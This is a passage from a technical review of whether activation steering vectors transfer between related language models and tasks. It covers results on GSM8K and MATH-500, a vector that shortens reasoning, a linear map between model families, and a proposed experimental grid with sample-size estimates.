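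The published successes are all between such related models. Wu and colleagues took a vector from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.6% to 77.5%, about 80% of the gain from the model's own vector, which raised it to 78.2%. Unlike the results for task transfer, this gain is clearly larger than chance would produce at a single layer, but it comes from one pair of models on one benchmark.

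Zhuang and colleagues made a steering vector in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and applied it unchanged to Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which are versions of that model trained further with reinforcement learning. The vector is meant to shorten reasoning, the opposite of cache steering, because these models already write long chains of thought and often reconsider steps needlessly. It represents the difference between paragraphs that begin reconsidering a step, with words like "wait", and paragraphs that continue the solution. The researchers subtract it whenever a new paragraph begins.

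Their main contribution is a filter for the examples used to compute the vector. They cut the text off just before each of 541 apparent reconsiderations and let the model continue ten times. At over half of these points, the reconsideration never reappeared. It reappeared in at least eight of the ten continuations at only 36 points, and they computed the vector from those. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent and includes, for comparison, SEAL, an earlier method that uses all the examples.

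| Model | Unsteered | SEAL | Filtered vector | Words per answer, unsteered to filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen (source) | 60.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 | 1,547 to 1,008 |
| Nemotron | 66.2 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 1,660 to 1,147 |
| DeepScaleR | 72.6 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 1,323 to 1,016 |

Gains of 15.4 and 8.6 points in the borrowing models are far beyond sampling error, so the vector does transfer between closely related models. It probably works by making them finish sooner. Zhuang and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. When they lowered the limit to 1,024, the unsteered source model fell from 60.8% to 18.2%, so its score depends heavily on having room to finish. DeepSeek-AI reported 83.9% for the same model, more than it achieved here with steering. The vector makes these models use fewer tokens, which is useful under a tight limit, but these results don't show that a vector can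 start or improve reasoning in another model.

Transfer between families is harder. A hidden state has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so nobody can add a vector from one to the other as it stands. Researchers could run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix $W$ that turns one model's hidden states into approximate versions of the other's:

$$\min_W \sum_i \left\lVert W h_i^{A} - h_i^{B} \right\rVert^2$$

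They could then steer model B with $W s$, where $W$ is the matrix and $s$ is the vector from model A. Zhuang and colleagues leave open whether steering transfers to more distant model families. Cache steering would need a matrix like $W$ for the values at every layer, and a rule for matching layers when the two models have different numbers of them.

*Nudging Hidden States*, the study of spoken questions, reports that steering vectors from a few written examples also guide a model's reasoning about speech. This is task transfer, because the model stays the same and only the form of the input changes. The result suggests that the useful direction does not depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

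### A test of transfer

The cache steering study already has most of what a proper test of transfer between tasks needs. The researchers could test each student's four vectors on all four benchmarks. They would set the steering strength using training questions from each vector's own benchmark, because a user with a new task has no labelled questions to tune on.

Each column of the grid would also need four references. The target's own vector shows how much there is to gain, and a random vector of the same length is a control. A vector pooled from the three other benchmarks tests whether mixing sources removes what is specific to each dataset. The fourth is a step-by-step prompt, which can be used on a new task or model without making or tuning anything, so a borrowed vector is only worth using if it outperforms the prompt.

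The test needs to be large because the gains are small. Half of cache steering's average gain with greedy decoding is 0.65 points, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 9,500 questions if two methods disagree on 10% of them. The four benchmarks together have about 5,500 questions, which is too few with one student, but six students would give about 33,000 answers. Adding a condition in which the prompt asks for a direct answer would also help, since own-task gains there can exceed 40 points and partial transfer would be easy to see.

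To test transfer between models, one could apply each instruction-tuned student's steering vectors to its base version, which has the same layers and vector size, and then use a fitted matrix to map them to a student from another family. The matrix should be fitted on ordinary text without worked solutions, so that the fitting can't introduce reasoning.

The grid would also help decide between the two accounts of what steering does. PIQA's solutions contain no arithmetic, so if its vector helped on GSM8K as much as GSM8K's own vector, the teacher's arithmetic steps could not be the cause, and a general push towards reasoning would be the better explanation. If each vector helped only on its own benchmark, the solutions would be supplying something specific to that kind of question, perhaps a method of solving it or just the layout of its answers.
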